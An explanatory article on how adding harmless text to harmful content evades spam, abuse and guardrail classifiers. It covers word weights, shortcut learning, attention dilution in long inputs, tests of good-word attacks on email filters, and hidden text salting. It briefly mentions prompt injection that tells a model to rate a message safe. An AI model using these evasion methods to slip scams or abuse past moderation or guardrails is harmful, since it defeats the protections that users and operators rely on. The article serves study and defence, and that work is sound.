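# How harmless content added to harmful content fools classifiers that rely on co-occurrence shortcuts

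## What is a co-occurrence shortcut, and why do classifiers learn one?

A content classifier is a program that scores how likely an email, post, advert or user account is to break a rule, then uses the score to label it, for example as harmful or harmless. Email providers use classifiers to divert spam, and online platforms use them to find abuse, scams and fake accounts. Nobody can list in advance every form that a scam or an insult may take, so engineers train classifiers on examples that people have already labelled. A classifier trained this way also learns many features that merely appeared alongside one label in the examples. A sender can exploit these features by leaving a harmful message unchanged and adding irrelevant, innocent-looking material, which lowers the score. Spam researchers call this a good word attack when the added material consists of words common in legitimate email.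 It differs from disguise, where the sender alters the harmful part itself, for instance by misspelling it.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier works on features, which are measurable properties of an item, such as whether it contains a given word, how long it is, or how old the account it came from is. The simplest text classifiers use a bag of words, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, define as the words of a text and the number of times each occurs, ignoring their order. During training, the program uses labelled items to set a number for each feature. To score a new item, it combines the numbers for the features present.

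The operator then chooses a threshold and flags whatever scores above it. The programmer Paul Graham built an early word-count filter for his personal mail, described in *A Plan for Spam* (2002), that flagged messages with a spam probability above 0.9. A false positive is a harmless item that scores above the threshold, and a false negative is a harmful item that scores below it. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, an early study of such filters, included a setting in which blocking one legitimate message was as bad as letting through 999 spam messages, which means flagging a message only when its spam probability exceeds 0.999. Someone who adds harmless content to a harmful item is trying to cause a false negative, and the higher the threshold, the less the added content has to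 lower the score.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a harmful-content classifier when harmful items are rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company looking for the 100 tweets in a million that discuss its pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is right 99.99% of the time but misses all 100. Researchers therefore report precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of harmful items caught. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A filter with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 score of 0.64, below the simple average of 0.7, because the formula gives more weight to the lower value.

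### From counts to weights

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless posts, and four words occur in them as follows.

| Word | Harmful posts containing it | Harmless posts containing it | Ratio | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 300 | 30 | 10 | +2.30 |
| claim | 200 | 50 | 4 | +1.39 |
| homework | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| recipe | 20 | 100 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

The log-odds weight of a word is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

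weight = ln(share of harmful posts containing the word / share of harmless posts containing the word)

A word equally common in both sets has a ratio of 1 and a weight of 0. A naive Bayes classifier, the standard word-count model, multiplies the ratios of all the words it finds, and using logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. The sum starts from the logarithm of the ratio of harmful to harmless posts in the training set. Here that logarithm is 0 because the two sets are the same size. A post whose only listed words are "prize" and "claim" scores 2.30 + 1.39 = 3.69, which means odds of 40 to 1, or a probability of about 0.98, that the post is harmful.

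The model is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another once the label is fixed. In real scams, "prize" and "claim" often appear together, so counting both at full weight overstates the evidence. The same error occurs with groups of harmless words that often appear together.

"Homework" is exactly as strong a sign that a message is harmless as "prize" is that it's harmful. Graham noticed that in real mail, words rare in spam lowered the spam probability as much as typical spam words raised it. Some cues were accidental. The code for bright red text was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term, and "describe" got the lowest spam probability the filter allowed because it never appeared in about 4,000 spam messages.

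### Why "homework" predicts innocence

A co-occurrence shortcut is a classifier's reliance on a feature that appeared alongside a label in training but does not itself make an item harmful or harmless. A classifier that gives the word "homework" a weight of −2.30 has learned one. The word predicts that a post is harmless because the people who write it are mostly students and parents talking about school, and people who send prize scams seldom have a reason to use it. This link depends on the topic and the author, so it fails when someone deliberately adds "homework" to a prize scam without making it harmless.

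Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word should carry any information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. On this view, nearly all of a classifier's word weights are shortcuts. Their example is "amazing", which occurs mostly in positive film reviews but also appears after a negation or in sarcasm, so a competent reader would not base a verdict on that word alone. If two labels are equally common, a word carries no information when the probability of each label, given the word, is exactly 0.5.

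They then work out how biased collection changes data that starts out meeting this condition. Suppose the collector discards a proportion *r* of the items that contain a word and have one of the labels. Among the remaining items with the word, the other label has probability 1/(2 − *r*), which is 0.5 when *r* is 0 and approaches 1 as *r* does. The "homework" counts fit the formula with *r* = 0.9, since 100 of the 110 posts with the word are harmless, a share of 0.909. A collector would get these counts by starting with 100 posts of each kind and discarding nine in ten of the harmful ones. The discarding doesn't have to be deliberate, because a search for scams that leaves out places where people discuss school has the same effect. Collecting more posts in the same way doesn't change *r*, so the skew remains, and a larger sample makes even small skews statistically detectable.

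This rule is probably too strict for content moderation. Gardner and colleagues grant that using "amazing" is sensible if the aim is only to sort reviews correctly. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies that almost every word correlates with the label to some degree, so the correlation cannot show which words are dangerous to rely on. Using a toy grammar, Eisenstein shows that a word can correlate with the label even when changing the word would not change the label, and that a word can affect the label without correlating with it. Deciding which words are safe to rely on therefore takes knowledge of the subject. For a scam filter, that mostly means knowing which words the sender can add or remove without weakening the scam. A prize scam has to mention a prize or something like it, but the sender can freely add "homework".

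### Where the skew comes from

Many co-occurrence shortcuts arise because harmful material is rare. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 tweets contains 10 to 300 abusive ones, too few to learn much from, so researchers use search terms to find abuse. As a result, one widely used dataset contains many tweets about whether women are fit to be football commentators, a subject that attracts sexist remarks. In that dataset, "commentator" and "football" are among the words most strongly associated with abuse.

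Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the collection and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most about 5% were abusive. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.80 within the collection, which dropped to 0.75 after they removed 25 topic words unrelated to abuse. A classifier trained on the same collection scored only 0.53 to 0.62 on five other abuse datasets. Authorship also skewed the data. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by learning the habits of three writers.

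These are mostly shortcuts towards "harmful", but the same process also produces shortcuts towards "harmless". For example, one of the original search terms, "gamergate", was associated with non-abusive tweets. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) also shows, in three datasets, that abuse is less likely than merely offensive language to contain the keywords. Searching for offensive words therefore brings in crude talk and misses a good deal of abuse.

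Labellers also create links between words and labels. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) builds on earlier findings that abuse datasets often treat tweets in African-American dialect as more hateful or offensive. One of those earlier studies, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), found substantial racial bias in every dataset it tested, and the bias tended to persist among tweets containing the same keywords. A word-count model trained on labels with this bias gives positive weights to dialect words and negative weights to other groups' vocabulary.

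When a training set has few harmful posts, a word can look like a sign of harmlessness purely by chance. If a word occurs in 2% of all posts, harmful or not, and the training set has only 50 harmful posts, there is a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that none of them contains it. Across a vocabulary of thousands of words, this happens many times. Real differences between the classes add to the effect, since harmless posts cover everything people ordinarily write about, while spammers, as Graham observed, use a narrow part of the language.

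### Why neural networks do the same

A neural network learns which features predict a label without storing word counts. It starts with random parameters and produces a score for each training item. A loss function measures how far the score is from the label, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to reduce that gap. Using any feature that helps predict the label reduces the gap, so training cannot distinguish a feature that makes a post harmful from one that merely tends to appear in harmful posts.

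In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training items and on new items from the same source, but fails on items from elsewhere, where the intended rule would still hold. Developers usually test classifiers on new items from the same source, so these tests don't reveal the shortcut. In the paper's toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its performance fell to guessing when the shapes moved. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector for X-ray scans that had learned to recognise individual hospitals, in one case by a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was at each. By the same logic, a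 spam filter can have an excellent F1 score on held-out mail even if much of that score comes from words like "homework".

When an easy feature and a harder one both predict the label, networks tend to learn the easy one first. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, gathers evidence that networks learn differences between class averages before more complex patterns, and that language models early in training track the frequencies of single words and word pairs. Those are close to the statistics in the table above. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified network initially learns the shortcut faster than the real feature if the shortcut is common enough in the training data and has a stronger signal.

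According to Geirhos and colleagues, cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor. Shah and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that joined a handwritten 0 to a car for one class and a handwritten 1 to a truck for the other. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the networks used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their output. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this experiment with another way of isolating a network's most important features, and finds that networks do use the vehicle half.

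The preference for easy features also varies with the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares plain gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser, on digit images with an added pixel that gives away the label. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright because it learned the pixel and the digit at the same time.

Can enough data cure the problem? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs a fixed number of bits to state, plus some extra bits for every item it predicts imperfectly:

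total cost = cost of stating the rule + *N* × average extra cost per item

where *N* is the number of training items. A crude rule wins when *N* is small. Say the shortcut takes 1,000 bits to state and wastes 0.5 bits per item, while the proper rule takes 11,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The proper rule becomes cheaper only beyond 10,000 / 0.4 = 25,000 items. But this works only if the proper rule predicts the training labels better. When incidental cues add real predictive power within the training data, as they do if all the racist tweets come from one account, more data moves the learner towards the cues. Marty and colleagues found both patterns in networks trained on artificially coloured and watermarked digits. This fits with Gardner and colleagues' point about sample size: more data of the same kind leaves the skew in place, and whether a network drops the shortcut depends on what the alternative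 has to offer.

### Shortcuts beyond single words

A shortcut can be a sentence, a tone or a subject as well as a word. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) sort text shortcuts into three classes (occurrence, style and concept) containing seven types in all. They planted each type in collections of reviews and trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the ratings. In one version, "honestly" appeared in none of the one-star restaurant reviews, a quarter of the two-star ones, and so on up to all the five-star ones. They then tested BERT on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern rearranged so that it no longer matched the ratings.

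| Class | What went with the rating | Accuracy, same pattern | Accuracy, rearranged pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | One term ("honestly") | 63% | 36% |
| Occurrence | Any of 15 synonyms | 64% | 45% |
| Occurrence | Naming a country or a city | 65% | 38% |
| Style | Formal or casual wording | 61% | 42% |
| Style | Imitation of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 60% | 33% |
| Concept | Which side topic the review covered | 79% | 66% |
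| Concept | Opinion on a side topic | 91% | 70% |

The first five rows concern restaurant reviews. The last two concern beer reviews in which BERT had to predict the rating for mouthfeel while the text also discussed aroma or appearance. BERT had not seen the test's country names in the training reviews, so it had learned the category rather than just a list of names. Zhou and colleagues planted these patterns at full strength, in reviews rather than in scams or abuse, and the effect mostly shrank as they weakened the pattern. The drops show what a model can learn to rely on, but they don't measure how much real moderation systems rely on such patterns.

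### A correlation is not yet a reliance

Naive Bayes calculates a word's weight directly from how often the word appears with each label, but a neural network's reliance on a word can differ from the word's skew in the training data. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to two language models and compared the words most skewed towards a label with the least skewed. The most skewed words raised the predicted probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points for a model trained on a large dataset, but by only 2 points for one trained on about a hundredth as much data. Gardner and colleagues caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same word in a sentence.

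Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, removed suspect features from whole texts without changing the true label, then measured whether the prediction changed. In one task, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten features that correlated with a label in the training data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, on six. One feature that neither model relied on had an odds ratio of 10, meaning that the odds of the label were ten times higher with the feature than without it. "Homework" in the four-word example has an odds ratio of 11. They also tested BERT on 13 strongly correlated word features in film reviews, with a single training run for each of two datasets. They found that it relied on none of them, since its prediction stayed the same when the word was removed and the sentiment kept. A table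 of counts can therefore suggest which features to test in a neural classifier, but two networks trained on the same data may rely on different ones.

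## How does adding harmless content change the verdict?

The classifier in the four-word example starts from even odds and adds up the weights of the words it finds. Suppose the sender of the prize scam keeps the offer and adds the word "homework", then "recipe".

| Words in the post | Score | Odds that it is harmful | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim, prize | 3.69 | 40 to 1 | 0.976 |
| claim, prize, homework | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
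| claim, prize, homework, recipe | −0.22 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.44 |

A probability threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0, so the classifier flags the first two posts and passes the third, although all three contain the same offer. With Graham's threshold of 0.9, which corresponds to a score of 2.20, adding "homework" alone would have been enough to get the post past the classifier.

Each added harmless word lowers the sum by its own weight, whatever else the post contains. The sender only needs harmless words whose weights add up to more than the gap between the score and the threshold, and the same words work on any other message with an equal or smaller gap. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, used this fact to compare two email filters, naive Bayes and logistic regression, which also sums weights but chooses them together to predict the training labels. They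 rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. On that scale, any words whose weights total −1 get half of the blocked spam through.

Naive Bayes also makes the sender's job easier because it treats each word as independent evidence. A paragraph about a school trip might contain "homework", "teacher" and "pupils", and the classifier subtracts the full weight of each.

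### Dilution

Some models average over a text instead of adding up. Take a harmful message of 20 words with an average weight of +1, and add 400 words with an average weight of −0.2:

mean = (20 × 1 + 400 × −0.2) / 420 = −60 / 420 = −0.14

A sum would have turned negative here too. The two methods differ when the added words are neutral, with a weight of 0. The sum stays at 20 however many the sender adds, but adding 400 lowers the mean from 1 to 20/420, or about 0.05. So a sender can get past a model that averages just by adding enough neutral words, if the threshold is above zero, but needs words with negative weights to get past a model that sums.

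Limits on input length can have a similar effect. Neural text classifiers process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and BERT accepts at most 512 of them. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) compares three ways of shortening a longer text: keeping the first 510 tokens, the last 510, or the first 128 and the last 382. If the classifier keeps only the first 510, a scam that follows 510 tokens of harmless text is cut, and the score is based only on the harmless text. Shortening can also lose important material that nobody tried to hide, since, as *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (2022) points out, the information needed to classify a document is not always in its first 512 tokens. Meta's newer *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a classifier that looks for attempts to manipulate language models, also has a 512-token window, and Meta advises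 developers to split longer inputs and scan every part.

Longer windows don't remove the problem, because of the way these models combine tokens. BERT and most current language models use attention, which gives each token a relevance score *e* and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight of token *i* = exp(*e*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*e*) over all tokens

The output is an average of the tokens' contents using these weights. The model can learn to give harmful words a high relevance score. But the weights must add up to 1, so each added token leaves less weight for the others. If one harmful token has a relevance score 5.7 higher than all the others, it gets 94% of the weight in a text of 20 tokens, 42% in a text of 420 and 3% in a text of 10,000.

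Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this is unavoidable. If the gap between the highest and lowest relevance scores is at most δ, no token in a text of *n* tokens can get a weight above exp(δ)/*n* at the standard softmax setting. They also show that δ has a ceiling in any transformer (the type of network built on attention) with a fixed vocabulary. The 5.7 in the example is the average gap they measured in Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on a computer program of about 4,000 tokens.

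A smaller attention weight doesn't have to change the verdict, though. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) explains that a network can learn to represent irrelevant tokens so that they add nothing to the average, and that a later step can scale the remaining signal back up.

In practice, many classifiers miss harmful content more often when harmless content is added. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 15 guardrails, which are models that screen what goes into and comes out of a language model. They put harmful texts inside Wikipedia passages that other guardrail runs had rated safe. As the total length grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of harmful items caught fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful text instead, the share fell only from 85% to 68%, so length alone explains less than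 half of the loss. In the six models whose attention they examined, the attention weight on the harmful text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of adding more text from the effect of adding text that looks innocent. These models may treat encyclopedia prose as a sign of safety, so some of the loss may come from harmless evidence cancelling harmful evidence, as in the four-word example. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) avoids part of this problem by giving three language models numbered lists of sentences and asking for the numbers of the harmful ones, instead of one verdict on the whole text. The models missed more harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones grew, and they generally found harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning of the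 list.

### Harmful and harmless evidence are not symmetrical

Adding a threat to a friendly message makes it threatening, but adding friendly remarks to a threat usually leaves it a threat. There are exceptions, such as a post that quotes a threat in order to report it. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) argue that treating hate speech detection as classification has a fundamental weakness because it neglects this asymmetry. A text is hateful if it contains some hateful material, but an ordinary classifier decides by which kind of material prevails. They argue that anyone can, in principle, force such a classifier to give a particular verdict by adding enough material typical of it.

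Developers let harmless evidence cancel harmful evidence mainly because it helps avoid blocking honest posts. A notice about a school baking contest might tell pupils how to "claim" a "prize" and also mention "homework" and a "recipe". It contains the same four listed words as the padded scam, so it gets the same probability of 0.44, and the classifier correctly lets it through. A classifier that looks only at these four words cannot tell the notice from the scam. If it ignored "homework" and "recipe", it would block both.

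A single harmful-looking feature can dominate a classifier's score. When Gröndahl and colleagues inserted a common swear word into "You are great", the toxicity score from Perspective, Google's tool for rating comments, jumped from 0.03 to 0.82, even though the sentence was still a compliment. Adding harmful content to a harmless text makes it harmful, but adding a feature that merely tends to accompany harmful content doesn't necessarily do so.

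Gröndahl and colleagues nevertheless suggest going back to methods that look only for signs of hate and ignore everything else. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar idea for small classifiers that work on the internal activations of Google's Gemini models. One design uses the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average, so long harmless text around a short harmful passage does not dilute the signal.

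### What the sender needs to know

A sender who knows nothing about the classifier can still guess which words to add. In one of their attacks, Gröndahl and colleagues appended 10 to 50 words drawn at random from the most common words in English books. The sender needs no knowledge of the training data for this, and common words are likely to occur in almost any training set. But random dictionary words made messages look *more* like spam to the filters Lowd and Meek tested, probably because spammers had already been using them.

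Senders can choose better additions if they know what innocent content typically looks like, and much of this information is public. Lowd and Meek compared how often words occurred in sources such as news articles with how often they occurred in an archive of spam. Words with a high ratio of the first frequency to the second made good additions. Naive Bayes sets its weights by nearly the same calculation, so a sender can approximate a filter's weights without seeing the filter.

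The sender does even better by seeing verdicts on test items, which anyone with an account at an email provider can get by sending messages to it. The most informative test item is one that the filter only just blocks. If it gets through after the sender adds a single word, that word must have a negative weight. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek study attacks on a classifier that sums the weights of features that are either present or absent. The sender starts with one item that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and wants to get the flagged item passed with as few changes as possible. The method starts with all the changes that would turn the flagged item into the passing one. It then drops any change that isn't needed and replaces pairs of changes with a single one wherever the item still passes. Lowd and Meek prove that when neither step is possible, the number of changes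 is less than twice the minimum. The number of test items needed grows only polynomially with the number of features, which keeps the method practical for large vocabularies. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knew the classifier perfectly.

A sender with access to the model can read its weights directly or, if it is a neural network, run a program that searches for effective additions. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes searches for short phrases that push a model towards a chosen label whatever text they are added to. In a task that involved judging how two sentences relate, most of the words the search found were among those most strongly associated with the target label in the training data. A table of co-occurrence counts would therefore have led to much the same words without full access to the model.

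NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a "white-box" attack the attacker knows everything, in a "black-box" attack little or nothing beyond perhaps the verdicts, and in a "gray-box" attack something in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical. Real attackers often seem to need very little. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

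### Why the same content works on different classifiers

A sender without access to a classifier can train a substitute, find additions that fool the substitute, and try them on the real target. This often works because the shortcuts come from the data, and two companies that collect posts separately will probably both find few prize scams that mention homework. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that, in general, classifiers trained on independent samples from the same source are likely to learn similar fragile features, so an input that exploits those features in one classifier will affect the others too.

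*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) measured the effect on film reviews. The researchers generated phrases to fool an LSTM, an older type of neural network, then added them to reviews for a classifier based on BERT, whose accuracy fell by 14% to 51%. The phrases also reduced the accuracy of an LSTM trained on a different collection of film reviews by 18% to 34%. These are sentiment classifiers, so the figures can't be applied to moderation systems, but they show that the attacker doesn't need to know the target's design or have its exact training data.

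How well an attack transfers varies widely. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) identify two main factors, the target's inherent vulnerability and the substitute model's complexity. The differences Ravuru and Srivastava found between BERT and RoBERTa also suggest that some additions will work on one model and fail on another. But attacks have transferred to commercial products. According to NIST, researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection system by training a copy of its model and using what they learned from the copy.

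### How it differs from other attacks

Disguising harmful words only removes evidence of harm, so adding harmless content, which supplies evidence of innocence, can lower the score further. If the sender misspells "claim" and "prize" so that the classifier recognises neither, the score falls from 3.69 to 0, and more misspelling can't lower it further. Adding "homework" to the disguised offer takes it to −2.30. The two methods also need different defences, because a spelling corrector can restore "prize" but won't remove "homework". Gröndahl and colleagues tested a combination of the two methods in which they removed the spaces from a hateful message and appended one friendly word, which was then the only word a word-based classifier could recognise.

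Poisoning, unlike the evasion described here, changes the classifier. NIST describes an attack in which spammers send emails full of words from legitimate mail so that the emails end up in the filter's training data, labelled as spam. The filter then learns to associate ordinary words with spam and starts blocking legitimate messages, and it may become useless. In the four-word example, "homework" would lose its negative weight if 100 of the 1,000 harmful training posts contained it, the same number as among the harmless ones. One padded email can do both, first evading the filter and later, if somebody labels it as spam, shifting the filter's weights.

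Adding harmless content differs from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a language model inside a document or web page. Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a model may carry out a command it finds in the data, such as one to rate the message as safe. Added harmless content contains no command, and it works on a classifier that only counts words and could not follow one.

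The best-known attacks on image classifiers change many pixels so slightly that a person sees the same picture, but the classifier labels it differently. The attacker usually calculates the changes from the parameters of the model or of a substitute model. Such changes are harder to hide in text because it consists of separate words, and replacing a word is usually noticeable. Added harmless content, however, can be long and visible. A scammer can attach several paragraphs about school to a prize offer, as long as the recipient still finds the offer and believes it.

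## How well has the method worked against email filters?

Lowd and Meek tested good word attacks on messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, then tested both on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of that month. They set each filter's threshold so that it blocked 10% of the mail labelled legitimate, though some of the blocked mail was spam that users had mislabelled. At this setting, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a false positive rate of 5%, which requires a higher threshold, the filters became easier to fool.

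### Guessed words and tested words

The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Lowd and Meek calculated these numbers from the typical weight of the words in each list.

| How the sender chooses the words | Test messages needed | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | 0 | No number works | No number works |
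| Most common words in ordinary English | 0 | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 0 | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| First words that pass a test | 3,083 / 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Best words found by testing | 61,982 / 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

In the last two rows, the first count of test messages is for naive Bayes and the second is for logistic regression. The ranges in the second and third rows cover four sources of ordinary English: news articles, written English, spoken English and posts on Usenet, an early discussion network. The best source against one filter was the worst against the other. In the third row, getting half the spam through took 112 added words from news articles against naive Bayes but 735 against logistic regression. A sender who did not know which filter a provider used could have chosen spoken English, which required at most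 256 added words against either.

Testing words against the filter made the lists much shorter. The quicker method added dictionary words to a message that the filter only just blocked, and kept the words that got the message through. The slower method also compared these good words with incriminating words to find the strongest. It needed about 16 to 20 times as many test messages but roughly halved the length of the list. Lowd and Meek think that sending 100,000 test emails is reasonable for someone trying to get 10 million messages through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

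Logistic regression was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to fool once the sender could test words. It had a few very strong weights. On a scale where −1 gets half the blocked spam through, its most negative weight was −0.63, so one word could supply almost two-thirds of the change needed. The most negative weight in naive Bayes was −0.13. When Lowd and Meek retrained logistic regression with a setting that favours smaller weights, the sender needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. They expected that shrinking the weights further would make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

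They also tried the attack on real spam, adding words to each message one at a time from a list of 1,000 until it got through or they had added 100. With words from the quicker search, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam than before and logistic regression 99.8% less. With the stronger words, naive Bayes blocked 87% less and logistic regression 99.9% less.

Retraining the filters reversed almost all of this. Lowd and Meek gave each filter 5,000 recent messages in which the spam contained added words, and duplicated them to give them more weight relative to the 500,000 older messages. Under attack, the retrained filters blocked between 0.15% less and 1.4% more spam than the original filters had blocked without an attack. This may slightly overstate how well retraining works, because Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies, from 1 to 100, that worked best on test data. They also assumed that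 an operator can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words.

### The dispute over random words

Filter companies disagreed about whether a sender could succeed without testing. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that innocent-looking words could carry spam past statistical filters such as naive Bayes. Process Software, which sold a statistical filter, claimed that such tricks had little if any success. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), an article in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin, pointed out that each company's opinion suited its product. Graham-Cumming also had a stake, as a developer of the free statistical filter POPFile.

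The published tests also had mixed results. In 2004, Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered copies got past POPFile. The same year, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu tested thousands of padded versions of a short spam message on two other filters. CRM114 caught every copy, but SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse.

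| Words added | Random dictionary words: copies passed as legitimate | Common English words: copies passed as legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| 100 | 0 of 1,000 | 943 of 1,000 |
| 200 | 269 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 400 | 858 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

Adding 50 common words was enough to make SpamBayes label 984 of the 1,000 copies "unsure". Training it on the original message helped only a little, since 735 of the copies with 100 common words still passed. But every copy came from the same spam message, consisting of a subject line, one sentence and a link. Graham-Cumming reports that critics also objected to the test emails' minimal headers, the technical lines that record a message's origin and route. Most statistical filters use headers heavily, so the test left out much of the evidence a real filter would have had.

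Paul Graham had given a reason to expect the method to fail. To outweigh incriminating words, a sender needs words that are especially common in the recipient's own mail, such as friends' names and terms from work, and these differ from person to person. This is a good argument for filters that each recipient trains on personal mail. It applies much less to a filter that a provider trains for everyone, the kind Lowd and Meek tested, because one list of words works against every mailbox.

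Even personal filters appeared vulnerable to common English words. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, examined the word counts of long-time POPFile users and found that 50% to 80% of the most common English words counted as evidence of legitimate mail, many of them only weakly. POPFile treated every repetition of a word as new evidence, so a sender could choose one common word and repeat it. They estimated that this would work 50% to 80% of the time. POPFile users normally reported that less than 1% of spam got through.

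In their example, the chosen word had a probability of 0.536 of indicating legitimate mail and 0.464 of indicating spam:

weight = ln(0.464 / 0.536) = −0.14

The original message had odds of about 5,800 to 1 of being spam, a score of 8.7. About 61 repetitions would have cancelled that score, and the researchers used 1,000. The weakness was specific to POPFile's way of counting, since filters such as SpamBayes ignored repetitions. Guillion and Graham-Cumming suggested limiting how often a word counts, or ignoring common and nearly neutral words.

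If the recipient reports such a message as spam, the filter adds 1,000 to its count of how often an everyday word appears in spam. After three such reports, each with a different word, POPFile blocked a legitimate email that it had previously passed. This is poisoning, although the Virus Bulletin articles also use that term for evasion.

Graham-Cumming concluded that the threat was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". The evidence supports this conclusion for random words, which mostly failed, and for filters that operators retrain often, but the conclusion is too optimistic about senders who test their words. Graham-Cumming proposed cutting off these senders' feedback, for example by blocking tracking images, which let a sender see that somebody has opened a message. But a sender with an account at the provider doesn't need tracking images. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*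 (Betts, Biddle and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers who send variants of a message to inboxes that they monitor.

### Hidden text salting

Several paragraphs of irrelevant text might make a recipient suspicious, but an email sender can hide them using a technique called hidden text salting. Many emails use HTML and CSS, the languages that control how web pages look. The sender can give text the same colour as the background, shrink it until nobody can read it, or instruct the mail program not to display it. A filter that reads the source of the message still processes every word.

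The method is more than twenty years old. A bug report last updated in March 2004 for SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, describes a real spam message that included many innocent words in white text. One of SpamAssassin's rules detected the invisible text, but the statistical part of the filter counted the words anyway. It gave the message a spam probability of 0.5, even though many of the message's words had appeared in earlier spam, and SpamAssassin classified the message as legitimate.

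Senders also disguise incriminating words by placing invisible characters inside them. Betts and colleagues examined 984 spam emails from 2003 to 2018 by hand and found hidden content in 370. Of these, 214 contained added passages, such as extracts from books or web pages, and 186 contained words broken up by hidden characters. Some emails had both. In 23 emails, the sender had inserted whole hidden words into suspicious sentences. Most of these 23 also used at least one of the other two methods, and none dated from after 2011. The researchers chose the emails to cover different years, lengths and amounts of hidden text, so the sample does not show how common hidden text is in spam generally.

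Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, monitored hidden text salting from March 2024 to July 2025 and observed a rise in its use. It found hidden material most often in the body of the email, but also in attachments, headers and the preview line that an inbox shows after the subject. One phishing email posing as a health insurer had a hidden preview line about soup recipes. Another, written in English and posing as a tool shop, contained hidden French words that confused Microsoft's language detection. Hidden foreign words can work even if they don't look innocent, as long as they make the system misidentify the message's language and skip the appropriate filter.

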